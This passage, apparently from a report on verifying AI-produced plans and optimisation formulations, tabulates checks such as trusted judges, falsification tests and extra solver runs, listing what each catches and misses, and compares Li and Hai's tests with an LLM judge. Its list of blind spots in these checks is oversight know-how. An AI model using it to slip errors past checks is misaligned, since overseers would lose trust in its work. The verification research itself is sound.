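| Review of the procedure | Written rules and a trusted judge | A skipped confirmation | A breach of a rule that nobody wrote down |
| Changed-data tests with a threshold | Extra runs of the solver | A forgotten weight limit | A forgotten rule that contains no number |
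| Falsification tests | The role of each number, and extra runs | A weight limit the wrong way round | A missing constraint, if there is no reference |
| Logical comparison | Two formal versions of the problem | Code that reverses a written rule | A requirement missing from both versions |
| Questions about concrete values | A solver and a trusted reader | A capacity divided by 10,000 | A misreading that the reader shares |
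| Trained network | Thousands of reference plans | A similar but wrong tool | A wrong order number |
| Rules on results | Expectations written in advance | A search that ignored a filter | A plausible result that breaks no rule |

Extra runs take the least work of these checks. The tests by Li and Hai need about 25 solver calls for a typical formulation, and these take a few hundredths of a second or less in total. ORSMT's comparison usually takes under a second, but it was conclusive for only 4 of the 14 problems with 1,000 or more constraints. Reference states and reference plans take the most work, because people have to solve the tasks first.

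A strong language model judge catches more errors than tests for provable faults. Li and Hai compared their tests with DeepSeek-V4-flash on 108 formulations with detectable errors. Both caught the same 62, the model alone caught another 43, and the tests alone caught one. But on a larger set that included 60 correct formulations, the model wrongly flagged about 12% of the correct ones, even after a vote among five of its answers, while the tests flagged none. Li and Hai therefore suggest acting on the provable faults first and treating the model's other objections as advice.

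No combination of extra runs can show which order to refund, because that depends on what the request means. A shop could add a rule that the refunded order must be the latest one over $50, and an ordinary program could enforce it with very little computation. But if a language model writes the rule and interprets "latest" as the last order in the unsorted, unfiltered list, the rule will select A31 for this customer and possibly the wrong order for the next.
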